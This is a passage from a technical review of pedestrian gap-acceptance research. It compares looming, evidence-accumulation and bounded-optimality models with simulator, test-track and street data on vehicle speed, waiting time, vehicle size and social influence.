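The formula uses the looming of the second car at the instant the rear of the first car passes. The simulated cars in Leeds were 1.95 m wide, so a car 4 s away at 25 mph had a looming of 0.0109 rad/s. The natural logarithm of this is −4.52, which gives a V of −0.28 and a predicted acceptance of 43%. The table compares the formula's predictions with what participants did.

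| Time gap | 25 mph, predicted | 25 mph, observed | 35 mph, predicted | 35 mph, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4% | 4.2% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 18% | 23.6% | 31% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 43% | 44.7% | 61% | 58.8% |
| 5 s | 66% | 69.4% | 80% | 82.9% |

Tian and colleagues estimated the coefficients without two of the twelve combinations, the 4 s gap at 25 mph and the 5 s gap at 35 mph. The predictions for both are within 3 percentage points of the observed rates.

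Looming also explains why pedestrians accept a 3 s gap at 35 mph less often than a 4 s gap at 25 mph. The distances are similar, but the faster car looms about 27% more.

In the table, the formula overestimates the effect of speed in the shorter gaps. It predicts that an increase from 25 to 35 mph doubles the odds of crossing in every gap. The observed odds rose by a factor of 2.1 in the 5 s gap and 1.8 in the 4 s gap, but only 1.2 in the 3 s gap and 1.1 in the 2 s gap. The 2 s figure means little because it is based on about 15 crossings at each speed. The 3 s figure is based on more than 80 at each speed and suggests that something besides looming affects decisions when the gap is short.

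The log odds of crossing fit a straight line much better against the logarithm of looming than against raw looming. In Tian's thesis, using the logarithm raised the share of variation between conditions that the line explained from 88% to 97.8% in the Leeds data, and from 76% to 97.7% for participants aged 20 to 30 in Lobjois and Cavallo's experiment. The slopes in the two experiments were also nearly the same, −2.04 and −2.14, even though one set its gaps in seconds and the other in metres.

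These averages over many people hide how abruptly each person switches from waiting to crossing. Tian also fitted a version in which each participant has their own baseline and sensitivity to looming, and its average slope was −6.47. Halving the looming multiplies the odds of crossing by about 4 in the pooled data but by almost 90 for a typical individual. Most people apparently have a fairly sharp limit, and the pooled curve is gradual because those limits differ from person to person.

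Tian compared this version with a conventional model that uses speed and time gap as separate inputs. The looming model did slightly better with one input instead of two. Its Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was 2119, compared with 2146 for the conventional model (lower is better). The comparison cannot prove that people use looming, because both models describe the data well and every car in the experiment was the same size.

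Tian and colleagues added two rules for streams of traffic. People are less willing to take a gap if its looming is at least as high as the highest they have already rejected, or if the next gap's looming is no higher than the current one's.

Someone who has rejected a gap with a looming of 0.02 rad/s, for example, becomes more likely to reject later gaps with the same looming or more. In the fitted model, this lowers the odds of crossing by about 70%, and a next gap that looms no more than the current one lowers them by about 40%. In one traffic sequence with three consecutive 3 s gaps, acceptance fell from 27.9% to 10.5% and then to 8.1%. Part of that fall may occur because people who reject the first gap are probably more cautious to begin with.

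The model also predicts when people set off. Tian and colleagues describe crossing initiation times with a shifted Wald distribution, which rises steeply and has a long tail, and let its shape depend on looming. With their coefficients, the average pedestrian starts 0.1 s before the first car has fully passed in the 2 s gap at 25 mph, and 0.35 s after in the 5 s gap at 35 mph. On the data used for fitting, this distribution described the times clearly better than a normal distribution. A shifted Wald distribution is also exactly what results when noisy evidence builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a threshold.

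### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Psychologists have long used such evidence accumulation models, also called drift-diffusion models, for simple laboratory choices. The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and noise makes the total vary around that trend. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to traffic. In traffic, unlike in most laboratory tasks, the evidence changes while the person is deciding.

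Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, let the drift vary from moment to moment. Their model first combines what the pedestrian sees into an adjusted time to arrival:

adjusted time = t + a·(d/v₀ − t) + b·(rate of change of t + 1) + c·(display on)

Here v₀ is 50 km/h, the speed a pedestrian expects before seeing the car. The weight a determines how much distance matters. If a is 0, the pedestrian decides by time alone, and if a is 1, by distance alone. If the decision depends on this quantity at a single moment, Petzoldt's average accepted gaps correspond to a weight of about 0.4.

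The b term responds to braking. At constant speed, the time to arrival falls by one second every second, so the term is zero. When the Leeds car began to brake 38.5 m away, its time to arrival was falling by only about 0.47 s per second, which made the term positive and favoured crossing. The c term adds further weight towards crossing when an external display is on.

In the next step, the model compares the adjusted time with a critical value and turns the difference into momentary evidence:

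evidence input = arctan(m·(adjusted time − critical time))

The input is positive when the car seems far enough away and negative when it does not. The arctan function limits its size, so an empty road does not trigger an instant decision. Finally, the accumulated evidence A changes according to

rate of change of A = −α·A + evidence input + noise

and the pedestrian sets off when A passes a threshold. The term −α·A makes old evidence fade, so a car that looked safe three seconds ago counts for less than how it looks now.

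The model predicts that most people start early when the time to arrival is well above the critical value, because evidence builds quickly. Near the critical value, noise matters more and starting times spread out. As a car approaches at constant speed, the input shrinks and eventually turns negative, so anyone who has not yet reached the threshold becomes unlikely to cross. The input jumps up again once the car has passed or has clearly braked. Crossings therefore form two clusters with few in between, as in Leeds. People who accept short gaps must also start early, because the evidence soon favors waiting.

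This model explains timing better than it explains the effect of speed. Researchers estimate the weight on distance from behaviour, so the model can reproduce a speed effect of almost any size without explaining what causes it. Pekkanen and colleagues also used one set of parameters for all 20 participants, although people differ in how cautious they are.

Other versions of the accumulation model change the threshold. Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, compare models with separate thresholds for crossing and waiting. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, using thresholds that fall as time runs out. Its model predicted decisions in conditions that were not used to fit it. Bontje and colleagues found that accumulation models often describe response times better than models with a fixed delay or a threshold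 on the current evidence, but do not consistently outperform other kinds of models. Most of the studies they reviewed did not test their model on new data.

### Acting as well as possible on noisy vision

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the speed effect, which Petzoldt and Tian both treat as a mistake, could be the best a person can do with human eyesight. In their account, called bounded optimality, people choose the actions that serve them best given the limits of their perception. The researchers specify what a simulated pedestrian can see and what it gains or loses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns when to cross from tens of thousands of simulated attempts instead of following a rule written in advance.

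The simulated pedestrian judges distance from how far below the horizon the car appears. With an eye height of 1.6 m, a car 45 m away is about 2 degrees below the horizon and a car 62 m away is about 1.5 degrees below. A small error in this angle causes a large error in estimated distance, which grows roughly with the square of the distance. The pedestrian then estimates the car's position and speed with a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each new observation against a prediction from the previous ones.

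The simulated pedestrian gains 20 points for crossing safely and loses 20 for a collision. It also receives a small penalty for waiting and, optionally, a penalty for stepping out in front of a car with a short time to arrival. Wang and colleagues call this optional penalty looming aversion, but it depends on looming divided by visual angle, which equals 1/t, where t is the time to arrival. Unlike Tian's looming, it is therefore the same for fast and slow cars with the same time to arrival.

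They compared four versions of the model with data from 20 participants, which Pekkanen and colleagues had also used. The table shows which patterns each version reproduced.

| Model version | More crossing at longer TTA | More crossing in front of faster cars | Earlier crossing in front of slow yielding cars | Earlier crossing when the car stops farther away | AIC | Average error in mean crossing time |
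|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no aversion | No | No | No | No | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Aversion only | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 1227 | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Noisy vision and aversion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1146 | 0.34 s |

A simulated pedestrian with perfect vision and no aversion crossed immediately whenever it was physically safe. Adding visual noise was enough to produce the speed effect, even though the model included no preference for faster cars. The full version used two parameters, visual noise and aversion, fitted separately to each participant. Using the same two values for everyone fitted the data nearly as well and lowered the AIC to 1098, so these data offer little support for individual values.

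Wang and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why noisy vision has this effect. Their best interpretation is that estimates of arrival time were more spread out for slower cars, which made caution worthwhile. This is not obvious from the model's geometry, because at the same time to arrival a slower car is closer and the pedestrian sees its position more accurately. Wang and colleagues use this greater accuracy to explain why people cross earlier in front of slow yielding cars. The spread in estimated arrival times must therefore also depend on how the filter estimates speed, and a different filter might produce a weaker effect.

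The human data also give only weak evidence on this point. Participants accepted more gaps in front of the faster car, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.057 and 0.077). The timing evidence was stronger, since participants pressed the button significantly earlier for the faster car when the car started 4.6 s away and did not brake.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

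The three explanations overlap. Looming could be the evidence that people accumulate, and responding to looming could be a good strategy for someone with noisy vision, as Wang and colleagues point out. The explanations still predict different results in experiments that change something other than speed and gap size.

In Tian's formula, replacing a car 1.8 m wide with a truck 2.5 m wide at the same speed and distance would roughly halve the odds of crossing. The models of Pekkanen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not use width, so they predict no change. Tian cites earlier studies in which vehicle size affected gap acceptance. This supports the theory that pedestrians rely on looming, the rate at which a vehicle's image expands, but people may also avoid trucks because being hit by one is worse. Showing the same vehicle at slightly different scales would help separate the two explanations.

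Researchers could test bounded optimality by changing how well people can see. The speed effect disappeared in the simulations with perfect vision, so it should shrink for real pedestrians when the car's distance and motion are easier to judge, such as in better light or with distance markings along the road. If people respond to looming instead, the effect should remain, because the markings don't change how fast the car's image grows. Researchers could also measure how accurately each person perceives distance and motion and check whether this predicts the size of their speed effect.

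The best way to test whether pedestrians accumulate evidence is to measure when they start to cross. Suppose a car brakes briefly and then returns to its original approach, so that its position and speed later match those of a car that never braked. A pedestrian who decides from the current view alone should then treat both cars alike, while one who accumulates evidence should be more likely to cross in front of the car that braked, until that evidence has faded. The experiment would need the full distribution of starting times, because average acceptance rates cannot reveal this difference.

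### Which mechanisms are needed together

Markkula and colleagues tested how many psychological mechanisms a model needs before it behaves like real road users. They chose five patterns from observations of traffic:

- Drivers speed up to assert their priority over a pedestrian.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary and stop short to encourage a pedestrian to cross.
- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car.
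- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

The simplest model selected the action with the best expected result half a second later. It reproduced the two patterns involving pedestrians and yielding cars. Adding the ability to infer the other person's intentions made some versions slow down in front of non-yielding cars as well, but none of them reproduced the drivers' behaviour.

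Simulated drivers stopped short and, to a modest degree, sped up only in versions of the model where people also valued the longer-term future and expected the other person to react to their actions. A driver in these versions brakes harder because the pedestrian is then more likely to go, which lets the driver move again sooner. However, these versions no longer reproduced pedestrians slowing down for non-yielding cars. Markkula and colleagues had by then tried 36 combinations of mechanisms, with up to 100,000 parameter settings each, so a poor choice of settings probably did not cause this failure.

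Adding noise to the simulated pedestrian's perception reproduced the missing pattern, but adding it directly to the decision did not. Overestimating the available time by half a second risks a collision, while underestimating it by the same amount only causes a delay. Equal errors in both directions therefore make going ahead less attractive on average, so the simulated pedestrian slows down.

The researchers then compared the more complex versions with the Leeds experiment, without fitting them to its results. The two clusters of crossing times appeared only in versions with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian filtering, which combines successive noisy observations as the Kalman filter does. The simplest of these versions also predicted well who would go first in the 1,280 encounters between human drivers and pedestrians in the linked simulators.

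This is good evidence that no single mechanism explains all the behaviour, but weaker evidence that people use these particular mechanisms. Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian has no separate accumulator, yet it also produced early and late crossings in front of yielding cars. With some parameter settings, Markkula and colleagues' simulated pedestrians or drivers stood still indefinitely, and the researchers excluded those settings from the comparison with the experiments. An extra penalty for looming was not crucial for reproducing the five patterns, but these did not include the effect of speed on accepted gaps, so the result is little evidence about whether looming explains that effect.

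### A simulated pedestrian with four actions

The models so far mostly describe when someone steps into the road. Wang, Ebel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian that keeps making decisions while it crosses. It crosses multi-lane roads with moving traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers use to develop automated vehicles.

The simulated pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. Its visual noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula in the earlier model implies that this is in radians, which would make it 5.7 degrees. That is much larger than the angle of a car 45 m away, which is only 2 degrees below the horizon, so the pedestrian would depend heavily on its Kalman filter to average out the errors.

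Every 0.3 s, the simulated pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision. It also loses 0.2 points per second and incurs smaller penalties for near misses, running and stepping back.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues tested whether it reproduced ten known patterns, using 6,000 simulated crossings in random traffic and separate controlled tests.

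| Known pattern | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Hesitating before stepping out | More common in dense traffic |
| Becoming impatient | Accepts a previously rejected gap after waiting |
| Accepting longer times to arrival more often | Reproduced |
| Accepting gaps in front of faster cars more often | Reproduced |
| Crossing earlier in front of slower yielding cars | Reproduced |
| Crossing earlier when a car stops farther away | Reproduced |
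| Turning back after starting | More common in dense traffic |
| Running or stepping back to avoid danger | Both more common when a car is less than 5 s away |
| Crossing all lanes in one go | More common in light traffic |
| Crossing in stages | More common in dense traffic |

All ten results went in the expected direction, though the last two are the same result counted twice, because every crossing was either in one go or in stages. Running increased only weakly with traffic density, with an odds ratio of 1.1 per density level and p < 0.1.

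It is less clear that people become impatient in this way. Tian and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found too little evidence that people steadily take more risks the longer they wait. In their experiment, participants were less likely to accept the same gap when it appeared again. The simulated pedestrian became more likely to accept a repeated gap, although it could wait much longer than the participants had to.

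For most patterns, the researchers compared only the direction of the effect with human behavior. For gap acceptance and responses to yielding cars, they also plotted their results next to data from Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues' 20 participants. The trends matched, but the crossing times and the range of accepted gaps did not. The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to different starting positions and to simulated cars whose speed fluctuated.

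The simulated pedestrian differs most from real pedestrians in safety. It was hit in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian, and both rates are far higher than those of real pedestrians. The rewards help explain the risk-taking. A collision leaves the pedestrian 160 points worse off than a successful crossing, while waiting another 10 s loses it only 2 points. It therefore scores higher on average by accepting an extra collision risk of up to about 1 in 80 to save 10 s, and the training method's preference for early rewards raises that limit further.

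The simulated pedestrian's collision rate rose to 9.5% on a map it had not trained on, then fell to 8.2% after further training there. Wang, Ebel and colleagues did not remove the perceptual noise, the decision interval or individual rewards one at a time, so they could not determine which of these makes the simulated pedestrian prefer gaps in front of faster cars.

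## Evidence from test tracks and real streets

A simulated car cannot hurt anyone, and the projector or headset may make its distance and speed harder to judge. Part of the speed effect in simulators could therefore come from the equipment. Test tracks have real cars, but researchers usually cannot let participants walk in front of them. Researchers can observe people crossing in front of cars on real streets, but they cannot control the speeds and gaps.

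### One experiment in three settings

In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) ran the same procedure in a projection room, in a headset and on a test track. Each setting had its own group of 30 people aged 20 to 35. The track was a parking lot near Munich with one straight lane, 4.8 m wide and 450 m long, and both simulators showed a virtual copy of it.

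Two cars approached from the right at 30 or 50 km/h, 1 to 5 s apart. Participants saw each combination of speed and gap twice. They stepped forward when they would have started to cross, but did not walk across the lane in any of the settings.

People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the projection room and 36.0% with the headset. Almost everyone rejected the 1 s gaps and accepted the 5 s gaps, so acceptance differed between the settings mostly for the gaps between 1 s and 5 s.

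| Setting | 3 s gap, 30 km/h | 3 s gap, 50 km/h | 4 s gap, 30 km/h | 4 s gap, 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 43.3% | 50.8% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Projection room | 38.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Headset | 18.3% | 28.3% | 51.7% | 73.3% |

Pedestrians were more likely to accept a gap when vehicles drove faster, significantly so in the projection room (p = 0.020) and with the headset (p = 0.037), but not significantly so on the test track (p = 0.103). Schneider and colleagues concluded that people are more sensitive to speed in simulators.

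The three p-values make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is. The estimated speed effect on the track had the same direction as in the simulators and was about two thirds as large. Its 95% confidence interval, in log odds, runs from −0.35 to 4.61, which includes both zero and the simulator estimates of about 3.0. With 30 people in each setting, the experiment could not distinguish a smaller speed effect on the track from an equal one. Higher speed also made people start later on the track, as it did in the simulators.

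If speed really has a smaller effect on the track, that would support the theory of bounded optimality, which predicts that speed matters less when people can see distance and motion more clearly. Schneider and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If people can judge a car precisely only within 100 m, they have 12 s to do so at 30 km/h but only 7.2 s at 50 km/h, and a display with limited resolution shortens these times further.

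The settings differed more clearly in when people started to cross. On the track, most people stepped forward before the first car had fully passed. In the simulators they started about 0.3 to 0.6 s later, which left them less time to cross. Schneider and colleagues calculated each safety margin from the person's starting time and usual walking speed. The margin was negative for 11.5% of accepted gaps in the projection room, 3.8% on the track and 2.8% with the headset.

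Gap size was related to starting time only in the projection room, where people started about 0.1 s later for each extra second of gap. That room had no image on the floor, so cars vanished while directly in front of the participant. People may have waited for the first car to reappear when the gap was long enough. But the Leeds simulator did project onto the floor, and people there also tended to start later in longer gaps, so the missing floor image is probably not the whole explanation.

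Other comparisons disagree about whether simulators make people more or less cautious. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldstein and Dyszak in which participants stepped back at the last moment they would still have crossed. They did so when the car was about 2 s away in a headset and 2.8 s away in reality, so they appeared bolder in the headset. Ye and colleagues summarise a comparison by Angulo and colleagues at a crosswalk in Virginia, where the critical gap was 5.12 s on the street and 7 s in virtual reality. (The critical gap is usually the gap that people are equally likely to accept or reject.)

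Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are slower to commit to any decision, which would make them look cautious when they have to step forward and bold when they have to step back. If so, no single correction factor can predict street behaviour from simulator results.

### Stepping, clicking and walking

Signalling a decision could also differ from acting on it. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (Qi and Menozzi, 2023) compared the two in the same participants, who wore virtual reality headsets. A car with a "self-driving" sign approached a crossing on a virtual road 7 m wide. Participants stepped back at the last moment they would have crossed in one task, and crossed at the last moment they found acceptable in the other.

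Among the 20 people with complete data, the critical gap was more than twice as large when they walked as when they stepped back, and they reported more stress when walking. The task may explain part of the difference, because someone stepping back only has to notice that it is getting too late to cross, while someone walking has to leave enough time to get across. Participants also found it unnatural to look for the last possible moment.

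*Pedestrian Behavior in Static and Dynamic Virtual Road Crossing Experiments* (2024) compared 30 people who clicked a mouse when they would have crossed with 30 who walked across a projected street when they felt safe. Overall, the two groups crossed about equally often (p = 0.79). The walkers crossed more often only in the easiest condition, when a car at 20 km/h started 35 m away.

Qi and Menozzi measured the limit of what people would accept, while in the other experiment the mouse and walking groups made ordinary choices about whether to go. Signalling may distort people's limits more than their ordinary choices. The 47.5% acceptance rate on the Munich track could therefore be too high for people who really had to cross, but the comparison with the simulators is still fair because everybody took the same step.

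### Accepted gaps on real streets

Researchers have measured gap acceptance on real streets since at least 1955. That year, Cohen, Dearnaley and Hansel found that about half of pedestrians accepted gaps of 4 to 5 s and almost nobody accepted gaps of 2.5 s or less, according to Petzoldt. They did not separate fast cars from slow ones. Later researchers filmed traffic and fitted logit models, which add up the contributions of gap size, speed and other variables to give the log odds of crossing.

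*A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (Khaki and Mohammadnazar, 2021) is based on 90 minutes of video, filmed on one weekday, of a crosswalk between intersections in Tehran. The road had three lanes and was 11 m wide. The 277 pedestrians in the video accepted 760 gaps and rejected 599.

The coefficient for gap size was 2.021 per second, so each extra second multiplies the odds of crossing by e^2.021, or about 7.5, if the other variables stay the same. The odds were about 6.4 times as high when the driver yielded. Vehicle speed (p = 0.85) and vehicle type (p = 0.30) had no significant effect. The paper gives inconsistent acceptance rates, such as 93% for a 3 s gap in one passage and 54% for the same gap in average traffic in another, so the coefficients are more useful than the rates.

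Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *To cross or not to cross?*, combined results from 14 publications on crossing between intersections. They found that one extra unit of time gap, presumably a second, multiplied the odds of crossing by 7.22, which is close to the Tehran result.

In the Leeds simulator, an extra second of gap multiplied the odds of crossing by only about 3. The type of simulator may explain part of the difference. When the gap grew from 3 to 4 s in Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the odds rose by a factor of 5.5 to 7.4 on the track and 4.8 to 7.0 with the headset, but only 3.2 to 3.6 in the projection room, which resembles the Leeds setup. The Tehran model also adjusts for eight other variables, which tends to make odds ratios larger.

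Pedestrians on wide roads often start crossing when there is a gap in the nearest lane, rather than waiting for one in every lane. They expect a gap to open in the next lane by the time they reach it, which researchers call a rolling gap. More than 80% of the observations in Tehran involved rolling gaps. At the average walking speed of 1.37 m/s, crossing all three lanes takes 8 s and crossing one takes 2.7 s. The gap that half the pedestrians accepted was 2.75 s, about the time needed to cross one lane.

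In *Pedestrian temporal gap acceptance behavior at unsignalized intersections in Kanpur, India*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Dutta (2020) analysed 2,401 gaps at six intersections and found a mean critical gap of 3.76 s. They also observed rolling gaps, which they think pedestrians resort to because drivers do not yield.

Another widely used set of recordings comes from two crosswalks on fast four-lane roads in Mumbai and Kolhapur. It contains 1,107 gaps from only 140 people, or about eight per person, according to Ye and colleagues' list of field studies. Some summaries give 1,107 as the number of pedestrians. Because decisions by the same person tend to be alike, the sample is less informative than 1,107 gaps from different people would be.

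*Critical gap estimation for pedestrians at uncontrolled mid-block crossings on high-speed arterials* (Pawar and Patil, 2016) compares several ways of calculating the critical gap from these recordings. The results ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 s, or 60 to 73 m. A half-second difference between cities may therefore reflect the method of calculation as much as differences between pedestrians.

### Why studies disagree about speed

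Suppose one pedestrian crosses whenever a car is at least 4.5 s away, and another whenever it is at least 50 m away. A car 60 m away will arrive in 5.4 s at 11.2 m/s (25 mph) but in 3.8 s at 15.6 m/s (35 mph). The pedestrian who judges by time crosses in front of the slower car and waits for the faster one, while the one who judges by distance crosses in front of both.

If both cars are 4 s away instead, the slower one is 45 m away and the faster one 62 m. The pedestrian who judges by time now waits for both cars, while the one who judges by distance crosses only in front of the faster car. Higher speed can therefore reduce crossing when researchers fix the distance and increase it when they fix the time gap.

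A single pedestrian can show both effects. In the looming formula, increasing vehicle speed from 25 to 35 mph doubles the odds of crossing if the time gap stays the same, but halves them if the distance stays the same.

The table shows which variables were held constant in each study when speed changed. Researchers fixed these variables directly in experiments, but adjusted for them statistically in most street studies.

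| Study | Setting | Held constant | Result at higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds experiment | Projection room | Time gap | More crossing |
| Schneider and colleagues | Projection room and headset | Time gap | More crossing |
| Schneider and colleagues | Test track | Time gap | Slightly more crossing, not significant |
| *Pedestrian Behavior in Static and Dynamic Virtual Road Crossing Experiments* | Projection room | Starting distance | Less crossing |
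| Mumbai and Kolhapur recordings | Street | Distance | Less crossing |
| Khaki and Mohammadnazar | Street | Time gap | No clear effect |

In the experiment with mouse clicks and walking, cars started 25, 30 or 35 m away. From 25 m, a car takes 4.5 s to arrive at 20 km/h but only 3 s at 30 km/h. People crossed less often in front of the faster cars, as expected if they took the available time into account.

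In *Modelling the pedestrian dilemma zone at uncontrolled midblock sections*, Pawar and Yadav (2022) analysed the gaps from Mumbai and Kolhapur as distances and found that speed significantly affected which gaps people were unsure about. Ye and colleagues report that gap acceptance fell as speed rose. *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* also models crossing by distance and speed, with the same result. In its model, speed stops mattering when the nearest vehicle is far enough away. Nearly all middle-aged adults cross if it is more than 75 m away, and nearly all elderly people if it is more than 95 m away.

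Other researchers compared speeds without holding either distance or time constant. In *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) used a roadside laser scanner to record 2,480 decisions at two zebra crossings in Xi'an. Vehicles averaged 28.1 km/h when people crossed and 32.1 km/h when they waited, but their average distance also differed, at 42.5 m and 19.6 m respectively. At these average speeds and distances, vehicles were about 5.4 s away when people crossed and 2.2 s away when they waited, so the available time could explain most of the difference in behaviour.

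Zhang and colleagues propose that pedestrians judge how hard the driver would have to brake to stop before the crossing. This deceleration is the speed squared divided by twice the distance to the crossing. A limit of 1.13 m/s² correctly classified 91% of the decisions, but they chose the limit using those same decisions. At a fixed time gap, the rule predicts less crossing in front of faster cars. With 4 s available, a driver would have to brake at 1.4 m/s² from 25 mph and 1.95 m/s² from 35 mph. People in Leeds crossed more in front of faster cars at the same time gap, so the rule cannot apply everywhere. It may work better where pedestrians expect drivers to stop for them.

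For *Pedestrian gap acceptance for mid-block street crossing*, Yannis, Papadimitriou and Theofilatos (2010) filmed a street in central Athens. In a later version of the paper, the vehicle's distance explained the size of accepted gaps better than its speed did. This result could arise whether or not pedestrians judge by distance, because a time gap is roughly distance divided by speed. If distances vary more than speeds do, distance will explain more of the variation in time gaps.

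The Tehran model includes the time gap, so its speed coefficient can be compared with the Leeds results. A 10 mph increase in speed is estimated to multiply the odds of crossing by 0.95 (95% confidence interval about 0.55 to 1.6). This interval includes the small speed effects at the 2 and 3 s gaps in Leeds but excludes the larger ones at the 4 and 5 s gaps. The average gap in Tehran was 3.3 s, so the two results may be compatible.

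The meta-analysis is harder to reconcile with the simulator results. Theofilatos and colleagues found that each one-unit increase in vehicle speed reduced the odds of crossing by 10%. The abstract does not give the unit, which could be km/h or m/s. If some of the 14 publications adjusted for distance and others for time, their average has no clear meaning. If all of them adjusted for time, pedestrians on real streets respond to speed in the opposite way from those in simulators.

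Such a reversal is possible because real drivers react to pedestrians, so a low speed may mean that a car is about to yield. Ye and colleagues also list a study from Babol, Iran, in which people accepted longer time gaps in front of faster vehicles. However, faster roads tend to be wider and have different traffic, and people can only accept gaps that occur in the traffic.

### Crossings recorded from moving cars

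*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues, 2019) combined an online experiment with recordings of real traffic. In the experiment, a task like Petzoldt's, 66 people estimated the time to arrival (TTA) of a simulated car that disappeared before it reached a line on the road. They overestimated TTA at 30 mph and underestimated it at 5 mph when the car was far away.

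The recordings came from about 200,000 miles of driving around Boston. Terwilliger and colleagues used software to find likely crossings and then checked the videos by hand, which left 284 crossings in front of a moving car. They calculated the TTA at the moment each pedestrian entered the car's path.

Terwilliger and colleagues compared 195 crossings by vehicle speed. People had less time left when the car was travelling at 20 to 30 mph than at 10 to 20 mph (p = 0.011). The two comparisons involving cars slower than 10 mph were not significant. The researchers concluded that people on real streets also overestimate how long fast cars will take to arrive.

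The recordings fit that explanation but do not test it directly, because the people who made the estimates were not the ones who crossed. The recordings also include no one who decided to wait, so nobody can calculate what share of gaps people accepted at each speed.

Braking could produce the same pattern without any misjudgement. In 34% of the crossings, the driver slowed down enough for the TTA to increase before the pedestrian stepped in front of the car. Braking puts a car in a lower speed group and can increase its calculated TTA, so low speeds and long TTAs would occur together because some drivers were yielding. Comparing only cars that kept a constant speed would help separate the two explanations.

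### Waiting time

Impatience should lead people to accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty, 2025) makes this argument for drivers who need to cross a stream of traffic. A driver who insists on a very safe gap waits longer on average. As the wait continues, urgency starts to outweigh safety and the driver accepts more risk.

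Their data support this for drivers. The critical gap was much longer for drivers who had just arrived than for those who had already stopped, and it then fell slowly as the wait continued.

The evidence on how waiting time affects pedestrians is mixed. In Tehran, each second of waiting reduced the odds of crossing by about 9%, so a wait of 10 s reduced them by about 59%. Ye and colleagues report that longer waits also reduced gap acceptance in Mumbai and Kolhapur. But they list a study of 11,500 pedestrians in Shanghai in which acceptance rose with waiting time, and another in Mumbai in which people who had waited longer accepted shorter gaps. They contradict themselves on Kanpur, reporting in their table that acceptance fell after long waits and in their text that it rose. Theofilatos and colleagues found no significant effect overall.

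Differences between people can hide the effect of impatience. Tian and colleagues note that people who tend to wait are often more cautious and less likely to accept risky gaps. Suppose half the pedestrians accept 50% of gaps and the other half accept 10%, and these rates stay the same however long they wait. Together they accept 30% of the first gaps. The bolder people tend to cross sooner, so those still waiting accept 24% of the second gaps, 19% of the third and 16% of the fourth. A researcher whose model treated everyone as alike would wrongly conclude that waiting makes people more cautious.

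Overall acceptance can decline even if everyone becomes impatient. If each rejected gap makes every person 2 percentage points more likely to accept the next one, overall acceptance still falls from 30% for the first gap to 22% for the fourth.

Khaki and Mohammadnazar's model has no term for how cautious each person is, so its waiting-time coefficient may largely reflect which people were still waiting. Sharma and colleagues' model also treats all drivers as alike, but there this kind of selection would hide impatience, so their results may understate it.

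Other findings suggest that pedestrians dislike waiting. In Tehran, people accepted the same gap more readily when traffic was denser. Khaki and Mohammadnazar suggest that people took short gaps because they expected a long wait otherwise. Theofilatos and colleagues found that each earlier attempt to cross multiplied the odds of crossing by 16.6, but people who made several attempts may have been more determined from the start.

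To measure impatience properly, researchers would need to compare how the same person responds to similar gaps after short and long waits. An experiment could also randomly vary how long participants face traffic before the first usable gap appears. Bold participants could not cross early, so everyone would still be waiting when that gap arrived.

### Vehicle size

People are usually less willing to cross in front of larger vehicles. Ye and colleagues list this result for Mumbai, Kolhapur, Kanpur and Kuala Lumpur, and vehicle size also affected which gaps pedestrians accepted in Athens. Sharma and colleagues found that drivers also want a longer gap when the oncoming vehicle is a truck.

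Vehicle type had no significant effect in the Tehran model, but the estimate is imprecise. The model codes motorcycles as 0, cars as 1 and heavy vehicles as 2, and each step up multiplies the odds of crossing by 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.32). This interval includes the halving of the odds that the looming formula predicts for a truck, so the Tehran result does not contradict those from the other cities.

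Sharma and colleagues attribute the effect of trucks to the greater harm trucks cause in a collision, but it is hard to tell from field studies whether pedestrians are responding to that harm or to looming.

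## How other pedestrians change the decision to cross

People waiting to cross often stand beside others watching the same traffic. A bystander may stand still, or may step into the road and so suggest that the gap is safe. A friend may want to cross together, and a crowd may be easier for drivers to see. Researchers often call all of these social influence, but findings about one may not apply to the others.

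### Following a neighbour into the road

*Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians* (Faria, Krause and Krause, 2010) compared where people stood at a road crossing with the order in which they set off. It found that when someone stepped out, the people next to them tended to cross before the others who were waiting. According to the summary in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues, 2024), a person was on average 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to cross if a neighbour had started.

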